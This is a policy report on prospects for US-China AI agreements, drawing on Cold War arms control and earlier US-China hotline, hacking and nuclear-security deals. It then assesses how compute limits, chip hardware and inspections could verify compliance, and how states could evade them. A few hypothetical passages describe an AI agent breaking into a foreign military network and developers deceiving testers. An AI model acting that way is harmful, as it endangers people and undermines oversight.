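Governments may keep agreements mainly because they promise only what they already intended to do. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this objection in 1996. They argued that a high rate of compliance shows little about the value of agreements if most require little change. Governments would be tempted to cheat on an agreement that required them to give up something they wanted, and it would need much stronger enforcement.

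Several of the Cold War agreements required little sacrifice from the countries that signed them. A hotline costs almost nothing. By 1963 both superpowers knew how to test underground, so they could stop polluting the air and still develop new bombs. SALT I did not limit multiple warheads, which the Americans most wanted to keep, and the United States had given up biological weapons more than two years before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. A list of agreements also makes the record look better than it was, because it leaves out proposals that failed, such as the Baruch Plan, the complete test ban that negotiators sought before 1963, and many lesser ones.

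The INF Treaty is stronger evidence that agreements restrained governments. The Soviet Union destroyed many missiles that it had recently deployed at great expense, and allowed American inspectors onto its bases to watch. Sixteen days after the treaty lapsed in August 2019, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty had forbidden. The speed of that test suggests that the treaty had probably been holding the United States back. The United States also expanded its missile defences after the ABM Treaty ended, though by then the technology and the threats had changed.

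New START will provide another test, but it is too early to know the result. In February, CFR's *Nukes Without Limits* judged that the United States and Russia both seemed ready to deploy more weapons. If they do, the treaty was restraining them, but if they stay near the old limits for years, it may have required little that they didn't already want to do.

The Biological Weapons Convention had demanding terms, but the Soviet Union's decision to sign it revealed nothing about what it would do. The selection argument rests on the assumption that a government planning to cheat will prefer not to sign. That is true only if cheating is likely to be exposed or punished. Otherwise, the government gives up little by signing and may even benefit, because its signature encourages the other side to disarm. So far the United States and China have promised each other an emergency line and more talks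 on AI. Keeping those promises would be weak evidence that either country would keep one that required it to give something up.

| Agreement | Time to reach it | How each side checks | Was it kept? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Six months from the American proposal | Regular use and testing | Yes | Faster contact in the wars of 1967 and 1973, including threats |
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | Ten days, after nearly five years of talks on a full ban | Own instruments | Yes, apart from leaks | Far less fallout, but more tests than before |
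| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Four years from the American proposal | Crews' own observation and yearly meetings | Mostly | Fewer serious incidents, by American accounts |
| SALT I freeze, 1972 | Two and a half years | Satellites | Largely | Launchers frozen while warheads multiplied |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Two and a half years | Satellites | One major Soviet violation | No nationwide missile defences for 30 years |
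| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Nearly three years from a British draft | No inspections | The Soviet Union broke it on a large scale | A strong taboo, but no restraint on Moscow |
| Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Under two years from the Geneva summit | Test messages every two hours | Yes | A lasting channel, with far fewer Russian notices since 2023 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Six years, with a break | Inspections until 2001, then own intelligence | Yes at first, but the US accused Russia of cheating from 2014 | 2,692 missiles destroyed, and no treaty since 2019 |
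| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991 | Eight days between announcements | No agreed means | By the United States, while Russia's record is disputed | Thousands of tactical weapons withdrawn |
| New START, 2010 | Nearly a year | Inspections until 2020 and data until 2023 | Limits broadly kept, though Russia suspended checks | Lower limits until February 2026 |
| Shenzhen declaration, 2026 | Not public | No agreed means | Too early to tell | A promise of dialogue with no date |

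## How have earlier US-China security agreements held up?

Washington and Beijing have made security agreements since the 1990s, but their emergency lines have worked much worse than the US-Soviet hotline. In the first hours of a crisis, Chinese leaders and generals have usually not answered American calls. Beijing has also suspended regular talks to protest other matters, especially Taiwan. The two countries have worked together better when their scientists had a defined technical job, such as replacing reactor fuel that terrorists could use in a bomb.

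### Unanswered calls

In 1994 aircraft from the American carrier Kitty Hawk tracked a Chinese submarine, and Chinese fighters flew within sight of them. An American military official in Beijing was later warned that Chinese forces would shoot to kill if it happened again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Encounters Routine for U.S. Patrol Missions*. The two governments responded with the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998, which promised "a stable channel for consultations" between their militaries (UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. and China have established a bilateral forum to resolve differences*). Unlike the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, the 1998 agreement left rules for crews to be settled later. Stars and Stripes reports that the two sides never worked out details such as radio frequencies and hand signals.

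The US and Chinese presidents got a secure phone link in April 1998. A year later, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and President Jiang Zemin refused to take Bill Clinton's call for several days.

On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, recalled in The Wire China that the Foreign Ministry "weren't accepting any phone calls from us". The ministry took 12 hours to respond, according to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026). The delay may have been due to disorganisation as much as policy. It was a Sunday morning, and according to a diplomat's oral history published by ADST (2016), nobody was in at the ministry and communication between Beijing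 and Hainan was poor. The 1998 agreement was little help because it mostly covered warships.

In February 2008, after years of negotiation, the two defence ministries agreed on a telephone link. Before the two principals can speak, one side must request a conversation, the other must agree, and officials must schedule it. Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) reports that the agreement allows at least 48 hours for a response, though it doesn't prevent a faster one. David Sedney, who negotiated it for the Pentagon, said that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings, but when the subject was sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders and then "nothing would happen". In March 2009, Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship. A former Pentagon adviser recalled that when the Americans called, the phone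 "just rang", and officials didn't speak until about 24 hours later.

In August 2022, Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin and General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. China cancelled meetings between theatre commanders, talks on defence policy, and the maritime consultations under the 1998 agreement. It also suspended cooperation on five subjects unrelated to Taiwan. According to CGTN (2022), the Chinese state broadcaster, these were illegal migration, criminal cases, transnational crime, drugs and climate change.

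The defence telephone link was not on the list. But when Austin used it in February 2023, hours after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defence Minister Wei Fenghe declined to talk. His ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere". The maritime consultations resumed in April 2024 (The Washington Times, 2024).

Washington also breaks off contacts to show displeasure. It suspended military exchanges after the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, and called off its secretary of state's visit to Beijing over the balloon. But American commanders generally want emergency lines to stay open when other contacts are frozen, while Beijing does not exempt those lines.

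### Why Beijing distrusts hotlines

American ships and aircraft regularly operate near China's coast, and Beijing wants them to leave. If a phone call can defuse the crisis after a collision, these missions become less risky for Washington, which may then order more of them. Freeman and McFarland compare this to giving seatbelts to speeding drivers. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment says Chinese leaders fear that effective hotlines "could actually embolden perceived American military provocations", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines*. The argument is coherent, but neither article offers evidence that the United States has flown more missions because a hotline existed. It was already flying them in 2001, seven years before the defence hotline was set up.

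Refusing a call can also be useful to China. Wang Xue of Nanjing University writes that China "deliberately refuses calls and delays communication to demonstrate resolve". Beijing loses little by doing this if it doesn't expect the crisis to turn into a war. Suspending a dialogue also gives it something to restore later. Freeman and McFarland find that China often negotiates new channels after a crisis, as it did after the 1996 Taiwan Strait confrontation, leading to the presidential link of 1998. Beijing's signature on a new channel may therefore be evidence that it wants better relations, but not that it intends to use the channel in an emergency.

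A simpler explanation is that Chinese officers lack the authority to talk. According to Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, they can't speak to foreign militaries in a crisis until Communist Party leaders have approved what they will say. Better equipment would not change that. But the silence towards Washington is at least partly the leaders' choice, because they delegate more on the disputed border with India. Local commanders there have at least six hotlines and can use them without a 48-hour wait.

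The defence link worked in the autumn of 2020. Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022) reports that Beijing had misread American actions as preparation for an attack on its outposts in the South China Sea. Unofficial contacts helped by passing Chinese fears to the Pentagon, and Milley reached his Chinese counterpart and assured him that no attack was coming. Beijing had reason to take the call because it wanted to know what Washington intended. In the balloon case, the United States had already shot the balloon down, and Beijing wanted to show its anger.

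This is moderately encouraging for the AI incident channel. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese military network, Washington would call to explain that it had not ordered an attack, much as it did in 2020. Beijing would have less reason to answer an American complaint about a Chinese model. Even if Beijing welcomed a call, it might take a day to reply while party leaders consulted one another, and an AI agent can act much faster than that.

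### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

The nearest precedent for a leaders' promise about AI is Barack Obama and Xi's September 2015 promise to stop hacking for commercial gain. In *A New Old Threat*, Segal and Laskai cite an independent commission's estimate that theft of intellectual property cost the United States more than $300 billion a year, and that China was responsible for 50 to 80% of the theft. The estimate is rough and includes theft by means other than hacking.

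Washington had been increasing pressure on Beijing over hacking since 2013. That February, the security company Mandiant traced years of corporate break-ins to a unit of the Chinese army. Obama raised the subject with Xi in June, though Edward Snowden's disclosures about American hacking weakened his case. In May 2014, American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with stealing from companies such as Westinghouse and US Steel. Obama signed an order in April 2015 that allowed sanctions on hackers and those who profited from their hacking, and by the summer his administration was reportedly preparing to use it against Chinese companies and individuals.

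On 16 September 2015, days before Xi's state visit, Obama called the alleged theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Sanctions would have overshadowed the visit, so Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the party's highest officials, to negotiate. The two presidents announced the resulting understanding on 25 September. *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft* (Spetalnick and Martina, 2015) reported that Obama still held out the threat of sanctions.

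According to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), the two governments agreed not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking intended to give companies a competitive advantage. A government could easily evade this promise by saying that it had not known about the hacking, or that it had wanted the data for national security, which the promise did not cover. It could make the national security claim about navigation software, for example, which is useful to both an air force and a company.

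Still, the 2015 text was more precise than anything Trump and Xi are known to have agreed on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) also affirmed the principle that states should not support such theft. The American fact sheet named the ministries and agencies that would take part in a new dialogue on cybercrime. They were to meet before the end of the year and twice a year afterwards, and to review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help with hacking cases. The two sides would use a hotline to deal with disputes over those requests.

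The best-known evidence on what happened next comes from FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), which examined 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It found 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. The monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Security executives and government advisers told Reuters (*Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S*, 2016) that China appeared to be keeping its promise.

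But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. The charges against the five officers came just before the decline, so American pressure is a plausible cause. Another is Xi's reforms, which were bringing the army's hackers under central control and stopping officials from using state resources for their own ends. Hackers may also have become better at hiding. Segal and Laskai describe how spying shifted from the army to the more skilled Ministry of State Security, which could have reduced the number of detected break-ins even if the theft continued. FireEye's data came from its own customers and investigations, so it would have missed much of the undetected activity.

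FireEye attributes the decline to a combination of Xi's reforms, public exposure and American pressure, and calls the agreement one point among changes that had been under way for years. The agreement can't have started the decline, but it may have helped prolong it. The dialogue the agreement created also worked at first. In June 2016 China sent senior officials to the second round even though the American homeland security secretary had pulled out after a mass shooting in Orlando, according to NDTV. An American official said the talks had gone well, though his government was not yet ready to say China was fully complying.

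By late 2018 Washington had concluded that China was not keeping to the 2015 agreement on hacking. Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement and described a resurgence of hacking over the previous year, according to Bloomberg. But he also said attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015, Reuters reported, so it is hard to call the agreement a success or to dismiss it as empty.

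Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the renewed theft. Beijing may never have meant to stop, only to avoid getting caught, or it may have kept the promise until Trump restricted Chinese investment and imposed tariffs, when it no longer had much to gain from keeping it. The timing of the resurgence favours the second explanation. But FireEye found a group collecting files on navigation software from an American technology company between August 2015 and March 2016. If this was commercial theft, China was breaking the promise from the start, though the promise allowed military spying. FireEye couldn't tell which it was without knowing who used the data.

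Obama got a specific promise partly because he could offer not to impose a penalty in return. Washington's chip controls are already in force, so Trump would have to offer to relax them or threaten something harsher to use them in the same way.

### Nuclear talks and arms for Taiwan

American and Chinese officials met on 6 November 2023 for their first formal talks on nuclear arms control in almost five years, according to The Spokesman-Review's *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales*. The meeting helped prepare for Biden and Xi's summit in Woodside later that month. No second round followed, and on 17 July 2024 China said it was holding off on further talks because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan.

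Washington had approved four arms packages for Taiwan since the talks, together worth about $1 billion. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists two sets of military electronics, spare parts for fighter aircraft, and a June package of drones and loitering munitions. The State Department replied that linking arms sales to nuclear talks "undermines strategic stability".

The Taiwan arms sales probably weren't China's only reason for suspending the talks. Beijing didn't announce a suspension when the first two packages came in December and February. In January a White House official was still urging China to respond to American ideas for reducing nuclear risks, according to AFP's *China says halted nuclear arms talks with US over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024). Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, thinks disappointing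 discussions between the two countries' arms control experts may also have contributed. If Beijing was getting little from the talks, it had little reason to continue them, and the arms sales gave it a public reason to stop.

Four months after the suspension, Xi joined Biden in the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. China was willing to make a promise about nuclear risk while refusing to discuss its nuclear forces. The one-sentence promise didn't require China to reveal anything about its arsenal, whereas continued talks might have.

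### Reactor fuel and nuclear security

Cooperation on protecting nuclear material lasted much longer. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, China's atomic energy authority worked with the US Department of Energy to keep such material from terrorists. Chinese officials visited American facilities, and the two sides held workshops on dealing with disloyal staff and designing physical barriers. In 2005 they jointly demonstrated equipment for guarding and accounting for nuclear material, according to Zhang in *Continuing and Expanding US-China Cooperation on Nuclear Security*.

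Presidents Obama and Hu Jintao agreed in January 2011 to build a training centre near Beijing, according to Thorpe's history of the project. The centre opened in March 2016, with China paying 65% of the cost and the United States 35% (China Daily, 2016). Five American laboratories took part.

The two countries also worked together to convert small Chinese-designed research reactors from highly enriched uranium, which can be used in a bomb, to low-enriched fuel, which can't. Scientists from Argonne National Laboratory and the China Institute of Atomic Energy converted one in Ghana in 2017 and another in Nigeria in 2018, according to NTI. The highly enriched uranium then went back to China. NNSA, the American nuclear security agency, thanked China for its "strong support" in Nigeria. The Nigerian operation took place during the trade war, and Defense News (2019) notes that Trump was then threatening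 to enlarge the American nuclear arsenal. At the end of 2018, reactors of the same design in Pakistan, Syria and Shenzhen still used highly enriched uranium, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials (2018).

Zhang wrote in 2016 that old political disputes had stalled this cooperation in the military sector, which holds China's weapons and most sensitive materials. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, argues in a history for the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) that contacts between the two countries' nuclear laboratories helped China become a responsible nuclear state. He also argues that Americans exaggerate how much China's weapons programme owes to theft. Hecker had extensive contacts with nuclear scientists abroad, so he knows the subject well but is not a neutral judge of how valuable such contacts are.

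Even this official cooperation has since stopped, which NTI (2026) attributes to strategic competition. In July 2026 NTI and two Chinese organisations held a nuclear security dialogue at the jointly built centre, but it was unofficial (track 2).

Cooperation on climate change has a more mixed record. In November 2014 Obama and Xi jointly announced targets for their countries' emissions after 2020, and they added to them at the 2015 summit (Wu and Zhang, 2015, *Xi, Obama take aim at cybertheft*). But Trump later withdrew the United States from the Paris climate agreement, and China suspended climate talks over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, so neither government kept climate separate from its other aims.

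### What the more durable agreements had in common

| Case | Technical work | Danger both sides felt | Leaders' part | Separation from Taiwan and trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence telephone link, 2008 | Little beyond arranging calls | In 2020, but not in most crises | Rarely involved directly | Weak |
| Promise on commercial hacking, 2015 | Regular review of hacking cases | Mostly an American grievance | Announced by both presidents | Weak once the trade war began |
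| Nuclear arms talks, 2023 | None known | Nuclear war, though China would not discuss its forces | Preparation for a summit | Weak |
| Nuclear security, from 2001 | Training, equipment and fuel conversion | Nuclear terrorism | Agreement on the training centre | Strong until at least 2018 |
| Climate announcement, 2014 | National emissions targets | Global warming | Announced by both presidents | Weak by 2022 |

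Leaders' attention helped start several of these efforts but doesn't explain which of them lasted, because the hacking promise and the climate announcement had plenty of it and didn't last. In nuclear security, both governments recognised the danger, specialists could finish the work without asking a president each time, and the subject had little to do with Taiwan or tariffs. These features appeared together, so five cases can't show which mattered most. The work was also comparatively easy to agree on, since neither country had to limit its weapons.

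Keeping talks out of public view may also help. From the 1950s until 1971, American and Chinese officials met regularly although their governments did not recognise each other. Freeman and McFarland report that these meetings may have been little more than shouting matches but are credited with lowering the risk of war at several points. Neither government had promised its public much from the meetings, so each had less to gain from suspending them dramatically.

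Exchanging methods for testing models is the current AI plan most like the nuclear security work, because specialists could do it and both governments fear misuse by terrorists. The incident channel looks more like the defence telephone link. Both plans depend on the two countries' trade negotiators, so if the trade truce collapses, Beijing could suspend the AI talks along with everything else those negotiators handle.

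## Could either country check that the other keeps an AI agreement?

The United States and China could probably check, roughly, a limit on the largest training runs, because such runs take thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and hundreds of people. They could hardly check the reported promise to keep humans involved in military decisions, because outsiders would see almost no evidence of whether it was kept. More exact methods exist mostly as designs and prototypes. Any such method would also have to be acceptable to the country being inspected, whose data centres hold secrets its rival wants.

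### Seeing enough without seeing too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why two states seldom negotiate arms limits when doing so could often produce the same balance of power more cheaply than an arms race. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. A state could remove that fear by letting inspectors look wherever they liked, but Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because inspectors who can find banned weapons may also learn how to defeat the permitted ones.

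An agreement therefore needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. Invented numbers in a simplified version of their model show how much inspection deterrence can require. Suppose a state spends 1 on secret arming, which has a 20% chance of success in a given period and is worth 20 if it succeeds. A state that cheats then gains 3 on average. Keeping the agreement is worth 5, which the state loses if inspectors catch it before it succeeds, or if it succeeds, because everyone would then notice. To make the expected loss equal the gain, inspectors must catch half of the attempts that have not yet succeeded. If success were worth 25, they would have to catch three-quarters.

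Suppose inspections thorough enough to catch more than 60% of attempts would reveal so much that the inspecting state would prefer to attack or build up its own forces. An agreement is then possible if success is worth 20, but not if it is worth 25. The more a government thinks it could gain from secretly racing ahead in AI, the more intrusive the inspections would have to be.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The Iraqi agency that hid the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. In recordings that surfaced later, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman claim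 that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off. That is hard to know, but the recordings are good evidence that a government may block inspectors even if it has nothing illegal to hide, and China or the United States might do the same over AI.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships without inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. The powers never agreed to limit aircraft, which would have required inspectors in factories. British leaders feared that inspectors would notice how few military supplies Britain had.

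AI makes the trade-off harder because an inspector who copied a model's weights would leave with the thing the agreement was meant to control. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a scheme suitable for road traffic statistics may be impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more dangerous for a state that controls its press and runs the relevant sites itself, which suggests that foreign inspectors are generally a greater risk to Beijing. Copying is a greater risk to American companies because they have the better models. A neutral agency could limit its reports to whether each country had complied, but both governments would have to trust it to be impartial and keep their secrets.

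### AI beside missiles and biology

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, attribute the difference to how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use and how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look more closely if a weapon looks like a civilian product, and a close look reveals more about activities outside the agreement if the same technology is used almost everywhere. They applied these two measures to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves.

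| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since about 1970: satellites could check the limits | Warships and aircraft: intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Military use is hard to tell apart | Production of nuclear fuel: intrusive inspections | Biotechnology since 1953, spacecraft since 1970, drones and cyber weapons: hardly any agreements |

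Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 Washington and Moscow failed to agree on a missile freeze, largely because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s most missiles stood in underground silos while space rockets still used well-known launch pads, and the Americans stopped asking for inspections. Spacecraft became harder to tell apart, because one that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to sabotage it. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989.

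Biology was a niche military technology until the 1950s, when advances in molecular biology began to give it many more uses. Vaynman and Volpe found only one agreement in their worst category, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors and which the Soviet Union broke. They expect AI to end up in the same category and call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable".

Vaynman and Volpe's forecast is convincing for most military software, since the same image-recognition program can sort parcels or pick targets. It is less convincing for frontier AI as a whole, because their data left out technologies that merely improve other weapons, and AI is largely a technology of this kind. Governments can also avoid having to tell military from civilian use by applying a rule to both. To enforce a limit on all training runs above a certain size, inspectors need to know how large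 a run was but not what it was for. Inspections could still expose secrets, because one data centre may serve many customers.

### What each promise would require

Large training runs leave physical traces. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty requiring strict oversight and audits of developers that use more than a set amount of compute. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues examine how governments could check compliance with rules on AI work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that developers had trained the models they declared, using the methods they declared, and that those models met the rules. They would also have to rule out both undeclared work in known data centres and secret data centres.

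The weakest of these checks determines how well the system works. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 30% chance of finding a secret data centre, a country that wanted to cheat would build the data centre.

Each country could partly check whether the other keeps a ban on releasing certain models, because anyone can see when a company publishes a model's weights. But someone has to test the model to find out whether the ban covers it, and by then others will have copies. Inspectors would need access to unreleased models to enforce the ban in advance. A company could also supply a banned model privately to an army or a chosen customer. Baker and colleagues note that tests of public products would miss this, and that a dishonest developer might recognise the testers and deceive them.

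The promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is the hardest of these to check. An observer of a drone strike can see what the drone hit, but not whether an officer chose the target, spent two seconds approving a machine's choice, or did nothing. The aircraft and most of the software could be the same in all three cases. Some military models are also too small to fall under any rule on large-scale computing. Inspectors would need the code and command records of a working weapon, which no army is likely to show a rival. Even those records might show only that someone pressed a button, not whether he had time to consider the decision.

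Each country could check the other's incident notifications mainly when an incident crossed the border. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network, Beijing might detect the intrusion and later trace its source. An incident that harmed nobody abroad could stay secret within the company. If Washington reported an incident late, Beijing would struggle to tell whether Washington had hidden it or only just learned of it. Baker and colleagues suggest making companies and governments responsible for reporting violations of an AI agreement, so that silence could count as a sign of complicity. Applying the same rule to incidents would give governments a reason to look for them, but it could penalise an honest government that had missed one.

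### One data centre, seen from outside

Governments can use some verification methods without the other side's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* calls these national technical means, the arms control term for satellites and other ways of gathering intelligence.

Suppose American analysts study a large Chinese data centre. Satellite pictures show its buildings, cooling equipment and power supply, and infrared pictures show the heat it gives off. They estimate that it uses 120 megawatts. If each chip takes 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site could hold 80,000 chips. If these match Nvidia's H100, the site is about as powerful as Huawei's data centre at Horinger, by Epoch AI's estimate. An H100 can do at most roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Assuming the chips run at 40% of that speed, the site does about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations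 a second.

Suppose also that an agreement forbids training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, a figure chosen only for illustration. The site could reach that limit in 36 days and perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. The analysts would then know that the site could break the rule, but not whether it had. Over the 90 days, the operator might have trained one model with two and a half times the permitted compute, trained three models that each stayed within the limit, or trained nothing and used the chips to answer customers' questions.

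Even the estimate of the site's capacity could be badly wrong. If the chips needed twice as much power for the same work, the site would take 72 days to reach the limit. Detailed power readings from inside the site could help tell training from ordinary use, but Baker and colleagues consider them too coarse to show exactly what kind of model a developer is training. They treat satellite pictures as a supplement to other methods, partly because a determined government could build underground or under water.

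### What inspectors could learn inside

With China's cooperation, the analysts could count the chips instead of estimating their number. Manufacturers would record who bought each chip and where it went, and inspectors would use hard-to-forge serial numbers to follow random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. Such a register is technically simpler than most alternatives, but compiling it would require tracing the chips already in use.

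Inspectors could then visit the site. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) assesses what each of the International Atomic Energy Agency's methods offers for AI. The agency's inspectors check buildings for hidden rooms during construction and use cameras designed to show if someone has tampered with them. Baker and colleagues think both methods could help in data centres, many of which already have security cameras. Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience with such methods, but counting every chip in a data centre doesn't show what the chips have been computing.

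To check that a country is keeping an AI agreement, inspectors would need records from the hardware. Baker and colleagues describe how AI chips could produce these records themselves. A security feature called secure boot would let a chip run only approved system software. That software would keep a log and sign a certificate showing which code and data had produced which model. A program that both governments had examined would then check the model in a protected part of the hardware and report only "pass" or "fail".

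The inspecting government would then get an answer without seeing the secrets behind it. American negotiators took a similar approach to the INF Treaty, using a sensor that detected banned missiles leaving a factory without revealing how the permitted ones worked. If such a system were secure, it would weaken Vaynman and Volpe's case that agreements can't control AI, because inspectors would no longer have to read a developer's code.

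Some of the technology for checking an agreement exists. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of the protected hardware, and the UK AI Security Institute has tried some of it in confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But making the hardware resist a hostile government is much harder. A graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security chips in 2020, and in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the relevant Intel and AMD technologies. Washington and Beijing would also have to trust chips that the other side might have designed. If the chips proved insecure, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

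Separate devices would avoid some of these problems. Network taps could copy a random sample of the data passing between chips for inspectors to compare with the work the developer had declared. Inspectors could also repeat random parts of a training run on other computers and check for about the same result. The inspecting country would supply and guard those computers, and the host country would control what left the room. But taps that captured all the traffic between chips would require companies to redesign the surrounding hardware, and a developer might find ways to fake a training record.

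Power sensors could show whether the chips had done more than the declared work, but only within a margin of error. If the sensors could miss a tenth of the work in the example above, the operator could complete a secret run of 10²⁶ operations in about a year.

Verification methods that rely on staff need the least preparation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues propose confidentially showing employees some of what their employer has declared and holding regular private meetings between employees and inspectors. Inspectors could also interview staff using an agreed list of questions, so that the interviews don't expose other secrets.

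A government could evade both by giving the forbidden work to a small, carefully vetted team, and such teams will get smaller as AI does more of the engineering. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret project to American inspectors would also take an enormous risk, whatever the agreement said. A defector did reveal the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme, but only after it had been expanding for about 15 years.

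Baker and colleagues list six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews, and national intelligence. If three layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation and worked independently, together they would catch seven out of eight violations. The real odds would probably be worse because the layers are not fully independent. For example, a security service that can silence whistleblowers can also coach the people inspectors interview.

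*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* claims that verification tools could let the two countries control the pace "without having to naively trust one another". That may become true, but Baker and colleagues, whose working paper has not yet had formal peer review, expect governments to be able to evade the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) also examines how to check several kinds of AI agreement, using assumptions about the technology and the politics that were deliberately pessimistic, according to IAPS, a research organisation whose staff contributed.

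### How a country could still cheat

Hidden data centres would be hard to rule out, especially as developers get better at spreading one training run over many smaller, less conspicuous sites. Baker and colleagues think chip registers and whistleblowers would still work in that case, but a new register would miss chips whose location was already unknown. By Epoch AI's median estimate, the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 would fill eight data centres like the one in the example.

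More efficient algorithms would gradually weaken any fixed limit on compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years a run of 10²⁶ operations would achieve what once took eight times as many. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would have to inspect more and more ordinary companies. Baker and colleagues doubt that any government could prevent violations indefinitely. They see inspections as a way to understand the newest abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

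A country could evade a limit on training entirely by stealing a model's weights or downloading open ones, since there would be no large training run to detect. It may need only a few chips to run the model or remove its safeguards, and most of the methods Baker and colleagues examine are designed for much larger operations. Security features in chips might one day keep weights encrypted and restrict them to approved hardware, but they would not affect unencrypted copies already in circulation.

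How much these weaknesses matter depends on what the countries agree to. Coe and Vaynman observe that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less inspection than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons matter less when each side has 100. An agreement to slow the growth of the largest training runs could likewise survive some cheating. A ban on a system that would give the first country to build it a decisive advantage would require near-certain verification, which none of these methods offers.

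### Promises that need little checking

For technologies like AI, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments regulate behaviour instead of limiting what each side has. A promise not to use AI agents against the other country's power grid would require no inspectors in data centres, because the victim would notice the attack. But governments can respond only after the damage is done. They may also take too long to work out who was responsible, or mistake an accident for an attack.

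The incident channel is easier to check, because each side can send a test message and see whether anyone competent answers. But a country has less reason to fear retaliation for hiding an incident that the other side is unlikely to trace, so a lack of reports would not prove that nothing had happened.

An exchange of methods for testing models would also need little checking. American and Chinese specialists could try each other's methods on their own models and judge whether they worked. A government might keep its best methods to itself, but the other would be no worse off for trying the ones it received. Neither government would learn from the exchange whether the other was secretly building a dangerous system, and would need inspectors or good spies to find out.

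## What could the leaders agree next, and how would it work?

The incident channel could work even if Trump and Xi don't trust each other much, because each would want a way to explain accidents. Exchanging test methods would take a little more trust, and agreeing on a definition of human control or a joint policy on terrorists would take more still. A ceiling on AI development would take the most trust, and neither president has proposed one.

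### An incident channel that works

The two governments have agreed to set up the channel but haven't published how it would operate. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that each would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would also need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one alerts the other. Dedicated technical staff would probably run the channel, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies.

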